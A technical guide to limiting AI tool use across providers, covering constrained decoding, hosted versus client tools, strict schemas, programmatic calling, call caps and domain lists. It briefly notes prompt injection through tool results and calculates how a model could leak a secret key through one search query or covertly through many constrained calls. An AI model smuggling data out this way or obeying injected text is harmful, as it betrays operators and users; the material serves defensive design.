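# Limiting what an AI model does with tools when the tools run on the provider's servers or inside its hidden reasoning

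## How a tool call is generated, checked and carried out

A large language model is a program that generates text, one small piece at a time. It cannot look up today's weather or refund an order by generating text alone, so developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary software such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a company's customer database. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Other software then reads the message and runs the tool.

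Two organisations are usually involved. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model and generates its output. The operator is the company or developer that builds a product on the model and is responsible for its use, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. Operators have reason to want limits on tools. The bank may be willing to let its assistant read an account balance but reluctant to let it move money or type a customer's name into a public search engine.

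A limit on tool use can be enforced at two places in the system, called constraint points: while the model is generating the text of the call, and when software carries the call out. (Operators can write instructions into the prompt, but those only make an unwanted call less likely.) If the tool runs on the operator's own computers, the operator controls the second point. If it runs on the provider's servers, the provider controls both points, and the operator can enforce limits only through the settings the provider offers.

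### One call, from scores to result

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own" but emits a request, which either the operator's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. The example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a question about the weather in Paris, shows the steps of a call from start to finish.

The operator sends the provider the user's question and a description of a tool named `get_weather`. The description includes a schema, a formal list of the tool's inputs and their types. OpenAI's software inserts the description into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the user's text, in a syntax that OpenAI trained the model on. The model never receives the tool's code.

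1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a higher score makes it a likelier continuation of the text so far.
2. A small program, the sampler, works from probabilities based on those scores and picks one token, which joins the text. Steps 1 and 2 then repeat. This repetition is the decoding loop, and everything a model outputs comes out of it, prose and tool calls alike.
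3. Software parses the finished call. The operator receives a record with an identifier, a tool name and the arguments (here, a location of Paris) in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and its own code unpacks them.
4. The operator's code applies whatever permission rules its developers wrote. Is this tool on the list? May this user see this account? Does an employee have to approve? A rule that takes effect here, when the call is about to run, is an execution limit.
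5. If the call passes, the code runs it. The weather service returns 25 degrees.
6. The code sends that result back to the model as more input, and the decoding loop starts again. The second request contains the tool description, the original question, the call and its result, and from these the model generates the sentence that the user reads.

Step 4 is optional. OpenAI's five-step outline of the process goes straight from receiving a call to executing it. The sample programs in the guide check only that the tool's name is a known one before running it. That is fine for the guide's horoscope function but would be reckless for payments. When OpenAI launched the feature, its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

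The same announcement also warned of a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted text in a tool's output led the model to perform actions that its user did not intend. This works because step 6 feeds into step 1. A tool's result becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next call, and a stranger may have written that result. Since a result can be plain text, an operator that refuses a call can use the same channel to return a sentence explaining the refusal in place of the data.

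### Setting a token's probability to zero

The earlier constraint point is between steps 1 and 2. By default, the sampler can pick any token in the vocabulary, even one that makes the JSON invalid. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a curly brace in the wrong place. Constrained decoding prevents this by having the provider's software work out, before each choice, which tokens would keep the output valid and mask the rest.

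The arithmetic is short. Let *p(t)* be the probability of token *t* before masking, and let *A* be the set of tokens allowed at this position. After masking:

*p′(t)* = *p(t)* / *P(A)* if *t* is in *A*, and *p′(t)* = 0 if it is not.

*P(A)* is the sum of the original probabilities of all the allowed tokens. Dividing each of those probabilities by *P(A)* makes them add up to one again. Engineers usually apply the rule to the raw scores. Together AI's *Structured outputs* describes software that sets the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Disallowed tokens add zero to that total, so the probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to one without a separate step.

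OpenAI's schema for `get_weather` accepts two units, celsius and fahrenheit. Suppose the model has generated the call up to the unit and, for simplicity, has a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Token | Probability before | Allowed by the schema | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| kelvin | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| celsius | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| fahrenheit | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| warm | 0.10 | no | 0 |

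Before the mask, the two allowed tokens, celsius and fahrenheit, had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75 and 0.25, so celsius is still three times as likely as fahrenheit. Kelvin was the most likely token before the mask, but now the model cannot generate it, whatever the user types or a hostile web page contains.

If the user in the example had asked for kelvin, the call would be well formed but wrong. OpenAI warns that a model can still make mistakes in the values of a valid object, and a schema leaves much else uncovered.

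The set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. For an object with a single field called "value", an opening brace is valid at the start but invalid once the output has reached `{"val`. OpenAI handles this by converting the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth, and checking the rules after every token. At launch, preparing the grammar took under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one, but only on the first request. Some other systems use finite-state machines, which are simpler. vLLM, an open-source inference engine (the software that runs an open-weight model), credits this approach to Willard and Louf's 2023 work. OpenAI objects that finite-state machines cannot generally express recursive structures, so they may fail to match brackets in deeply nested JSON.

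Masking makes a model follow a format more reliably than training alone. In OpenAI's August 2024 test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored under 40%, while a newer one trained to understand such schemas scored 93%. Adding the mask raised the newer model's score to 100%. An operator that wants a real limit needs the mask, because a tool that handles a million calls a day would otherwise receive tens of thousands of malformed ones. The mask can't guarantee a valid call if the model refuses the request or the output hits its length limit halfway through an object.

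OpenAI applies the mask to a tool's arguments when the operator turns on strict mode in the tool's definition. The operator supplies only the schema. Because the mask runs inside the decoding loop on the provider's machines, the operator cannot add other rules at that stage unless the provider has built a setting for them.

### Who carries the call out

The weather tool was a client tool, meaning the provider returns the call to the operator, whose code determines whether and how to run it. Anthropic reports that tools developers define and run themselves account for the vast majority of tool-use traffic.

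A hosted tool is one that the provider executes on its own servers during a request. Anthropic hosts web search, web fetching, code execution and a tool that searches for other tools. The operator switches the tool on in its request. In the ordinary case described in Anthropic's *Server tools*, the response contains both the call and its result, so the operator has nothing to execute. Steps 4 and 5 still happen, but in the provider's code. The operator can ask for an execution limit, such as a list of domains the search may use, but relies on the provider to apply it.

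Sometimes a third party runs the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and a remote MCP server is a third party's tool server that the provider can call. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) gives an example with an online shop. In a few lines of code, the operator sends OpenAI the address of the shop's server and a request for some toner pads. OpenAI's servers call the shop's server, which adds the pads to a cart, and the operator receives a confirmation and a checkout link. For the operator, this is much like using a hosted tool, except that the operator must also trust the third party.

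The kind of tool depends on whose machine runs the code, and product names are a poor guide to that. Anthropic publishes the schemas for tools that run shell commands, edit files and control a desktop, and it trained Claude on those exact schemas, but the operator's application executes them all. OpenAI launched its computer use tool as "built-in", alongside hosted web search, but the tool outputs a series of mouse and keyboard actions, which developers translate into commands in their own environment.

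### From returned functions to searches inside the reasoning

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023, with two models trained to recognise when a call was needed and to output its arguments as JSON. OpenAI returned every call as text for the developer to carry out, so the developer could stop an action by not performing it.

Hosted execution began on a small scale that same year with the Assistants API. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* describes its code interpreter and document retrieval, which took over work that developers had previously done themselves. The larger change came on 11 March 2025, when OpenAI released the Responses API, its current main interface for developers, with web search and file search built in. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) explains that a single request could now cover several tools and several turns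 of the model. OpenAI presented this as a convenience, which it surely was for most developers.

By then OpenAI was also selling reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On 21 May 2025 it announced that two of these, o3 and o4-mini, could call tools and functions "directly within their chain-of-thought". OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* adds that the company trained them to use tools this way. A model could now reason, search, reason about the results, and search again before starting its answer.

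Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before its answer and that the provider withholds, encrypts or only summarises. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens and reports how many there were, but does not return their text. One problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Operators can opt in to a summary. They can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form, which they cannot read but can send back with the next request so that the model continues from where it was.

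### Six searches

Suppose the bank's assistant has to find out who ultimately owns a small supplier, and the chain of ownership has six links. Each search finds the company name needed for the next one, so the six searches have to run one after another.

With a client tool, the operator's code sends the question and receives the first search call. It checks the call, runs the search and sends back the result, and then receives the second call. The exchange takes seven requests, and the operator's code receives six search calls before the answer. Suppose the fourth query combines the supplier's name with that of a customer whom the bank is quietly investigating. The code can catch this before any search engine receives the query, and it can refuse the call, remove the customer's name, or hold the call until an employee has looked at it.

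With a hosted tool, the operator sends one request, and the rest happens on the provider's servers. The model generates a search call, the provider runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next call. If the model makes six searches, all six may run before the operator can act, unless the provider's loop pauses, as it can on a long turn. OpenAI returns an item for each search call, and according to OpenAI's *Web search*, the item usually includes the queries, but the operator sees them only after they have been sent.

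Three things complicate the comparison. If the searches had been independent, the model could have generated several calls in one response, as OpenAI tells developers to expect. The operator would then have had fewer stops, although it would still have seen every call before running it. Stops also add delay, since each requires at least one extra round trip, and Anthropic acknowledges that on light tasks the delay can be longer than the work itself. Speed is a fair part of the appeal of hosted tools. Finally, a stop only gives the operator a chance to refuse a call. If the operator's code runs every call it receives, as the sample programs do, it will refuse nothing at any of the six stops.

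### Inside the reasoning is a different question from on whose server

The May 2025 announcement introduced both new hosted tools and tool calls inside reasoning, and people have often confused the two since. When a call happens is separate from who executes it. A call can happen inside or outside the model's reasoning, and in either case the provider or the operator can execute it. The operator can therefore still have a say over a call made during reasoning it cannot see.

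| | Call made outside reasoning | Call made during hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Client tool** | The call stops at the operator, whose code runs or refuses it. Example: OpenAI's horoscope function on GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off. | The call still stops at the operator, who cannot read the reasoning behind it. Example: the same function on GPT-6 Astra. |
| **Hosted tool** | The provider runs the call. Example: OpenAI's non-reasoning web search, which passes the user's query to the search tool and relays what it finds. | The provider runs the call, and often many more, before the answer. Example: OpenAI's agentic search, where the model reads results and may search again. |

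The top right cell, where the model calls a client tool in the middle of its reasoning, is the one people get wrong. Generation has to stop at the call because the model cannot run the operator's code. The provider returns the call along with a reasoning item that the operator cannot read. The operator runs the tool or declines to, then sends back the outcome with the reasoning item, and the model resumes its reasoning. If the bank uses a client search tool with a reasoning model, generation still stops six times.

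In that cell, the operator has to judge a query without its context, except perhaps a summary of the reasoning. It also has to decide at the stop, because changing a tool result later can lose reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, if the operator rewrites an earlier tool result, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that came after it.

Fewer models now fit the left-hand column, at least at OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject any request to turn reasoning off, so an operator that wants those models has to accept hidden reasoning, but it can still choose the row for each tool. To get its six stops back, the bank can leave OpenAI's web search out of the request and define its own search function.

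## Find out which tool calls a schema can limit

If the bank defines its own search function, it also writes the function's schema and can turn on strict mode. But many tool calls fall outside any schema the operator can write, and the operator would want to stop some calls that do fit a schema.

### The answer and the tool calls have separate schemas

Anthropic offers two easily confused features that use constrained decoding. With JSON outputs, the operator supplies a schema for the model's answer, while strict mode applies a schema to a tool's inputs. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* shows both in one request from a user planning a trip to Paris. The schema for the answer has two fields, a summary and a list of next steps, and the schema for the `search_flights` function requires a destination and a date.

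An operator that sends only the schema for the answer has not limited the flight searches. According to Anthropic, the grammar for JSON outputs applies only to the model's direct output, not to tool calls, tool results or thinking. The grammar resets between sections of the response, so the model can reason in free text and still finish with valid JSON. A developer can't tell what the model searched for by inspecting its final answers, even if they all match the schema.

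| Part of the response | Does the answer's schema limit it? | Does a strict tool schema limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No | No |
| Inputs the model writes for the operator's own function | No | Yes, if strict mode is on for that function |
| Inputs the model writes for a hosted tool | No | Only at Anthropic, and only with Anthropic's schema |
| Inputs that a program computes | No | No |
| Tool results | No | No |
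| Final answer | Yes | No |

Tool results are out of reach because the model does not generate them, so the sampler has nothing to mask.

Google's *Structured output* similarly recommends output schemas for formatting the final response and function calling for taking action along the way. In one sample, a Gemini model receives two tools, Google Search and a web page reader, along with a schema that has three fields: the winner of the latest Euro football championship, the score and the scorers. The schema fixes the format of the answer but doesn't limit what the model searches for, or how often, before it answers.

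### Who writes the schema for a hosted tool

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that a tool call's input follows the tool's schema and that the tool it names is in the request. In its example, a booking system needs a whole number of passengers. Strict mode ensures that the system gets the number 2, where the model might otherwise supply the word "two" or the string "2".

Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists strict mode as available on every tool except the connector for remote MCP servers, the computer-use toolset and the browser toolset. It therefore works on web search, web fetching and code execution, even though these run on Anthropic's servers.

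In Anthropic's examples, the operator declares web search with a type, a name and perhaps a cap on the number of searches. The declaration contains no input schema, because Anthropic wrote that schema itself. The resulting call has one field, `query`, which holds free text. Strict mode can therefore ensure that the query is a string, but the bank has nowhere to specify that the string must not contain a customer's name.

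Anthropic's API rejects a request that sets strict mode on the computer-use or browser toolset. The operator's application can still check each click and keystroke, because it runs them itself. The operator can also disable individual tools in these sets. Anthropic then removes the disabled tool from what the model receives, but the model may still try to call it, so Anthropic advises developers to return an error if that happens.

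OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface, lists the fields that each kind of tool accepts. Functions take `parameters`, which holds the operator's schema, and `strict`. Web search, the code interpreter and the current computer tool have no field for a schema. Web search takes a list of allowed domains, a switch for live internet access, an approximate user location and a setting for how much search material to include. The code interpreter takes a container and a list of permitted callers, and the computer tool takes only its type. Remote MCP tools have no schema field either, but the operator can choose which of them the model may use and which need approval. Custom tools run in the operator's code and take free text instead of JSON, with an optional format for the input.

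Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* likewise declares Google Search and code execution without a schema. The limit on the operator's own functions depends on the mode. In `ANY` mode the model must call a function, and in `VALIDATED` mode it can call one or answer in text. Google ensures that calls in both modes follow the function's schema, but doesn't promise this for `AUTO`, the default when the request contains only functions. Adding a built-in tool such as Google Search changes the default to `VALIDATED`, which tightens the limit on the operator's own functions but leaves the search query without a schema.

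| Provider | Operator's own function | Hosted web search | Hosted code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Operator's schema, with strict mode | Anthropic's schema, with strict mode | Anthropic's schema, with strict mode |
| OpenAI | Operator's schema, with strict mode | No schema field | No schema field |
| Google | Operator's schema, in `VALIDATED` or `ANY` mode | No schema field | No schema field |

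The operator cannot write the schema for hosted search or hosted code execution at any of the three providers. The operator can use other settings, such as domain lists, but those are execution limits.

### When a program fills in the arguments

The model can also write a program that makes the tool calls, instead of writing each call itself, token by token. Anthropic and OpenAI both call this programmatic tool calling. The program sets the arguments when it runs, outside the decoding loop.

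Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have stayed within budget. If the model calls the lookup tool directly, it needs 20 round trips, and thousands of expense items are added to its input. With programmatic calling, the model writes one Python script that runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. Each time the script calls the lookup function, it pauses, and Anthropic returns the call to the operator. The operator's code runs the lookup and sends back the result, and the script resumes. The model receives only the script's final output, a few lines naming the employees who overspent.

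A schema has trouble limiting arguments that don't exist until a program runs. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program loops over five sales regions and inserts each region's name into a database query. The model generates the program's text once, and Python assembles the five queries as the program runs, so the sampler never picks the tokens of the finished queries. A program could just as easily copy an argument from an earlier tool result or decode it from a string that looks like gibberish.

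A token mask can't check an argument that a program computes. Masking the program's text wouldn't help much either, unless the grammar were so narrow that the program could no longer compute anything useful. Software can still compare the finished argument with a schema when the call is made, and for a client tool the operator's own code can do this. But that check is an execution limit, and for a hosted tool the provider would have to apply it.

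In versions of its web search and web fetching tools dated 20260209 or later, Anthropic sets the default caller to code execution, so that a program can filter the results before the model reads them. Earlier versions default to direct calls. A developer who updates the date in the tool's type may therefore move every search out of the decoding loop and into Python without realizing it.

The `allowed_callers` setting controls this. If the operator sets it to `["direct"]`, the model writes its queries itself again, and the filtering stops. Quality probably drops as a result. On two benchmarks of multistep web research, Anthropic found that adding programmatic calling to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. With direct calls, a mask could check the query, but the only schema available is Anthropic's, which has a free text field. I don't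 think limiting what the model searches for is reason enough alone to make this change.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the setting is binding. Its page on server tools says that `["direct"]` restricts a tool to direct calls, but *Programmatic tool calling* says only that the model "is guided" to call the tool in the permitted way. For a client tool, the operator can enforce the restriction either way. Every returned call has a `caller` field that shows whether it came directly from the model or from a program, so the operator's code can refuse the wrong kind.

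Anthropic does not let an operator-defined function use strict mode and also list code execution among its callers, so the operator has to choose between strict mode and programmatic calling for each function. It is unclear whether this ban covers web search, because the *Tool reference* applies it to user-defined tools, while *Programmatic tool calling* applies it to every strict tool. An operator that sets strict mode on a recent version of web search should test whether the API accepts the request. Even if it does, a program still computes the query.

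The choice between strict mode and programmatic calling is easy for many customer-service products. On a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom tasks, where the model makes one or two calls per turn, Anthropic found that programmatic calling left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. A bank assistant that looks up one balance at a time can therefore keep strict mode and lose nothing, but an assistant that reconciles thousands of invoices would use more billed input tokens without programmatic calling.

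OpenAI's version runs JavaScript in an isolated environment and has the opposite default. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* says the model calls a tool directly unless the operator opts that tool in to programmatic calling. The eligible tools include functions, remote MCP tools, shells and the code interpreter, but not web search. The guide does not name strict mode as incompatible. It tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call in their own application, even when the call comes from a program on OpenAI's servers, and to prefer direct calls for anything that writes data or needs approval. Both precautions are sensible whether or not strict mode works with programmatic calls.

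### What strict mode leaves open on the operator's own functions

A schema limits tool calls best when the operator defines the function, strict mode is on, and the model calls the function directly. Even then it leaves gaps, which differ by provider.

Suppose the bank wants to cap refunds at 500 pounds. JSON Schema, the standard language for these schemas, has a `maximum` keyword, but Anthropic's API does not support it and returns an error if the schema contains it. The API also rejects `minimum`, the keywords that limit the length of a string, and any upper limit on the number of items in a list. A strict email function at Anthropic can therefore require a list of recipients but cannot cap it at three.

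Developers can work around some of this. Anthropic's flight example limits the number of passengers by listing the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as the only permitted values. Simple patterns also work, so `^\d{8}$` would limit an account number to eight digits. A refund cap is harder, since the bank would have to list every permitted amount. It could instead offer a few fixed amounts, or simply check the amount in its own code.

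There is a trap here for developers who write the cap in Python. Anthropic's software libraries can transform a schema that contains unsupported constraints into one that the API accepts. The request then succeeds, but the mask does not enforce the cap, because the API has no way to express it. (The Java library rejects such a schema before sending it, which is less convenient and safer.)

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum`, `maximum` and a maximum number of list items among the constraints it supports, except for fine-tuned models (those a customer has trained further). Google also supports numerical bounds in its output schemas. A bank that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may therefore have to enforce a refund cap itself if it had relied on OpenAI to do so.

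When a schema lists permitted values, Anthropic does not guarantee that the model's output will match their capitalisation. If the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", and the response completes normally with no error. This is harmless in a label, but it could matter in code that blocks transfers to "External account" by comparing strings exactly, because the code would not block a transfer to "External Account". Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values.

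Refusals and cut-off outputs are exempt here as well. When the model refuses, Anthropic still returns status code 200, the usual web signal for success, and reports the refusal only in the field that gives the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the status code will treat a refusal as a valid result.

Finally, Anthropic limits each request to at most 20 strict tools. The request's strict schemas and the answer's schema can together have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. Four strict tools with six optional parameters each would reach the limit of 24. The limits exist because each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar, and Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds. Anthropic advises operators with many tools to reserve strict mode for the critical ones and rely on the model to follow the other schemas without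 it. That works for a limit on a payment function as long as the function is one of the strict tools.

OpenAI's condition is more general. It promises that strict mode holds "on supported models and request configurations". In October 2026 a developer reported on OpenAI's community forum that a strict schema for the answer worked in ordinary requests but not in background requests. One forum report is weak evidence of a fault, but it is a good reason to test the exact configuration that will go into production.

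### Thirty forms, or 6 × 10¹⁹⁷

A schema describes the form of a call. Whether it also limits what the call can do depends largely on how many different calls fit that form. For simple functions, these calls are easy to count.

A function that fetches a bank statement might have two fields, the type of account (current account, savings account or credit card) and the number of months to cover (1 to 10). This allows 3 × 10 = 30 possible calls, few enough for a developer to list and consider each one.

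A search function whose only field is free text allows too many queries for anyone to review. ASCII, the basic character set for English text, has 95 printable characters, so there are 95¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷, possible queries of exactly 100 characters.

The count also determines how much information a call can carry out of the system. A call with *N* equally available forms can carry log₂ *N* bits. Secret encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long, which gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys.

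| Input | Possible forms | Bits per call | Calls needed to carry a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-value field and ten-value field | 30 | 4.9 | 53 |
| Account number of eight digits | 10⁸ | 26.6 | 10 |
| Free query of 100 printable characters | 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ | 657 | 1 |

If a key is in the model's input, a single search query is long enough to send it to whoever runs the search engine. The key takes up 64 characters in hexadecimal. Limiting queries to 40 characters would not prevent the leak, because a denser encoding would fit the key into 39. Both the query containing the key and a harmless query about the weather would be valid under the schema.

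The statement function is much safer, but as the table shows, each call can still carry a little information. Over 53 calls, a model could in principle spell out the same key through its choice of account type and number of months. This is far-fetched for a bank assistant, and someone would have to be watching the calls to read the message. Still, a schema limits what each call can contain, not how many calls the model makes, so an operator worried about leaks also needs to cap the number of calls.

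A schema limits a code field even less than it limits a search query. Strict mode on a code tool can require the field to be a string, but any program is a string. Even if a provider also masked every token that was not valid Python, a program that averages a column of salaries would pass, and so would one that tries to upload the column to a stranger's website. Whether the upload succeeds depends on the container's network access.

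Even when a schema allows only a few calls, it doesn't determine which of them a customer is permitted to make. All 30 statement calls fit the schema for every customer, including one who has no right to see the savings account because it belongs to a former spouse. Permission depends on who has signed in, what that person has agreed to and perhaps what happened five minutes ago, and the schema in the example contains none of this.

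The operator sends the schema with each request, so it can tailor the schema to the user. The bank's code knows who has signed in, and could list only that customer's accounts as permitted values. The mask would then exclude everyone else's. This is a real limit for any permission that the bank can determine in advance. However, Anthropic has to compile a new grammar for each new schema, which delays the first request. It also caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, separately from messages and without the same protections for health data. It tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of schemas, and a bank might reasonably want to keep account numbers out too.

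OpenAI's simpler recommendation is to leave out any argument whose value the operator's code already has. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function needs no order number. The model calls `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and the operator's code supplies the order. The call now has only one possible form, so the model cannot refund the wrong order. It can still call the function when no refund is due, and the bank's code has to catch that when the call arrives.

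### Are schemas hard limits on learned tool use?

Current models have learned in training when and how to use tools, but a mask can still rule out any token. It is tempting to conclude that a schema is a hard limit on whatever tool use a model has learned. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model's tool calls come out of the decoding loop.
2. The operator can attach a schema to each tool.
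3. The provider masks every token that would break the schema.
4. Every call that fits the schema is one that the operator would allow.

Therefore, no habit from training can lead to a call that the operator would not allow.

The premise about the decoding loop holds when the model writes a call's arguments itself, but fails whenever a program computes them, which is the default in Anthropic's current web search. The model has learned to write programs as well as calls, so this exception covers a good deal of learned tool use.

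At all three providers, operators can attach schemas to their own functions but not to hosted search or hosted code execution. They also have the least control over those hosted tools in other ways.

The premise about masking is the strongest of the four. Where strict mode applies, the model cannot output a masked token, no matter how strongly training favoured it. The documented exceptions are fairly narrow, and an operator can handle most of them with a few lines of code that check each call again when it arrives. OpenAI and Google recommend checking anyway in their guides.

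The last premise is the weakest. It is plausible for a function with a few closed fields, where someone has checked every combination and would accept any of them from any user. But it is false for nearly any function with a free text field, and it has no chance of being true for code.

The conclusion therefore holds for a fairly small class of tools. The operator must have defined the function, the model must call it directly with strict mode on (or Google's equivalent), and every input the schema permits must be acceptable. A function that takes only a temperature unit qualifies, and one that takes only the choice of a branch for an appointment might. If a function has both closed and free fields, the schema is a hard limit on the closed fields only.

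The bank's ownership search is not in this class. If the bank uses OpenAI's hosted search, it has no schema to write. If it defines its own search function, it can write one, but the model still needs a free-text field because nobody knows the company names in advance. The model could also enter the name of the customer under investigation in that field, so the bank's own code still has to catch that query.

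## Set the limits the provider offers

If the bank keeps a hosted search tool for its ownership checks, it can choose whether the tool is available, how often it runs, which websites it covers, and whether code on the provider's servers has a network connection. It cannot define what an acceptable query looks like. Most of the available settings are execution limits. The model can still generate a call that breaks one, but the provider's software then returns an error or leaves out the forbidden results.

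| Setting | Where it takes effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the tool out | Execution: the provider has nothing to run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool choice | Generation | `none` rules out all tools | `none`, or a list of allowed tools | `NONE` mode, or a list of allowed function names |
| Cap on calls | Execution | `max_uses`, for each web tool | `max_tool_calls`, for all built-in tools together | No setting in the function-calling guide |
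| Allowed domains | Execution | Search and fetch | Search, up to 100 | No setting in the guide |
| Blocked domains | Execution | Search and fetch, but not alongside allowed domains | Search, up to 100 | No setting in the guide |
| Search without live access | Execution | No setting | Yes | No setting in the guide |
| Network for hosted code | Execution | Always off in the standard API, adjustable in Managed Agents | Off unless the organisation and the request both allow it | No setting in the guide |
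| Organisation-wide settings | Mostly before generation, when the API checks the request | Web search switch and domain lists | List of hosts for containers | No setting in the guide |
| System prompt | Instruction only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The samples in Google's guide to function calling contain no domain list, cap or network setting. Google may well document such settings elsewhere, so an operator that prefers Gemini should check before assuming there are none.

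The method in the last row is the least reliable. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, an operator can use the system prompt to make the model search more or less readily, but needs `max_uses` to enforce a limit. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that "Model behavior is not a security control". A few actual settings are also weaker than they look. For example, OpenAI's `search_context_size` adjusts how much search material the model receives, but OpenAI does not tie it to an exact number of tokens or sources.

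### Which tools, and how many calls

Leaving a tool out is the firmest limit. In OpenAI's Agents API, a newer service for running agents, built-in search stays off if the operator omits it, even when the prompt asks for a search. A hostile web page can't turn it on either.

When an operator leaves out a tool, it is hard to know what else brings the same ability back. For example, an operator might leave code execution out of an Anthropic request but include a recent version of web search. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* explains that the newer web tools start a container automatically, so code will still run unless the operator limits web search to direct calls.

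Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running whole agents in its cloud, has a similar problem. Its standard toolset contains eight tools, all on by default. Anthropic's *Tools* gives the example of a coding assistant with web fetching disabled, but the shell stays on, and a shell with network access can download a page with `curl`. Operators can instead set the default to off and enable tools by name, which is safer.

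Tool choice works earlier, since it affects whether the model starts a call at all. Some option names mislead people. OpenAI's `required` and Anthropic's `any` force the model to call some tool, so they set a minimum and not a maximum. OpenAI's list of allowed tools restricts the model to some of the tools the operator sends, so the operator can send the same full set each time and keep the prompt cache useful. Google's equivalent lists function names, so it suits the operator's own functions better than hosted search.

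Anthropic's `max_uses` caps how many times the model can use a tool in one turn, which covers everything the model does in response to one user message. A turn can span several requests if the provider's loop pauses or the model calls a client tool. Failed searches count towards the cap, although Anthropic doesn't bill for them. If the model goes over the cap with a direct search, it receives an error and can carry on with its answer. If a program goes over the cap, its run ends with an error.

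When a turn continues in a new request, Anthropic counts the direct searches from earlier requests toward the cap, but not the searches a program made. If the cap is 8 and the turn takes three requests, the model can make at most 8 direct searches, but programs could make 8 in each request, or 24 in all. This exception for programs applies by default in recent versions of web search.

The bank's ownership chain needs six searches, so a cap of 3 would stop it halfway, and a cap of 6 would leave no room for a failed search. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. Web fetching has no cap unless the operator sets one. OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` is a single number for all built-in tools in a response, so heavy use of the code interpreter can use up the allowance for search. (Developers have reported caps and blocklists that did not hold,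 so both need testing.)

### What a domain in the list covers

A domain list is easy to get wrong because the matching rules can differ even within one provider. At Anthropic, an entry for `example.com` also covers all its subdomains, such as `docs.example.com`, while an entry for `docs.example.com` covers only that subdomain. Web search accepts a path after the domain, but web fetch compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches a page the model tries to fetch. The `allowed_hosts` list in Managed Agents follows different rules again.

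| Entry | Address | Web search | Web fetch | `allowed_hosts` in Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | `docs.example.com/guide` | Match | Match | No match |
| `docs.example.com` | `api.example.com/guide` | No match | No match | No match |
| `example.com/blog` | `example.com/blog/post-1` | Match | Never matches | Paths not permitted |
| `*.example.com` | `docs.example.com/guide` | Rejected | Rejected | Match |

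The path rule has opposite effects in allow lists and block lists. If an operator allows only `example.com/blog`, web fetch can't read anything on the site, and somebody will soon complain. If the operator blocks `example.com/private`, web fetch can still read the private pages, and probably nobody will notice. To keep web fetch out of those pages, the operator has to block the whole domain.

Automatically including subdomains is riskier in an allowlist. On `github.io`, a hosting service for personal and project websites, each subdomain can belong to a different person. Allowing `github.io` for one useful manual would also allow any page an attacker publishes there. The operator should list the manual's own subdomain instead.

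Anthropic accepts a list of either allowed or blocked domains in a request and returns an error if it receives both. An operator that wants to allow `example.com` but block its user forum therefore has to list the acceptable subdomains one at a time.

OpenAI is less clear about combining allowed and blocked domain lists. Its guide offers up to 100 allowed domains *or* up to 100 blocked ones, but its sample request for medical research contains both, with five health sites allowed and Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia blocked. The blocked list would have no effect there, since none of those three sites is on the allowed list. OpenAI's TypeScript library omits the blocked list from its type definitions, and the sample includes a comment to suppress the resulting type error.

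OpenAI can also search saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The operator sets `external_web_access` to false, or chooses the `cached` mode in the Agents API. This keeps website owners from seeing a visit as it happens, but the information may be out of date. OpenAI's older tool, `web_search_preview`, ignores the setting and searches the live web, and it has no domain filters. A developer who copies the new settings into an old integration may therefore get a live, unfiltered search.

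A domain list limits the results of a search, but it does not limit what the query says or keep the query from reaching the company that runs the search index. In Managed Agents, Anthropic drops search results from hosts outside `allowed_hosts`, which may leave an empty page, whereas `allowed_domains` on the search tool restricts the search itself to the listed sites. An operator that wants useful results has to set both.

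### Network access for hosted code

Anthropic's standard code tool has no network setting because its container has no network access. The tool's definition consists of a type and a name. The container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and a fixed set of software packages, and the model can't download more packages. Anthropic isolates the container from the host machine and from other containers.

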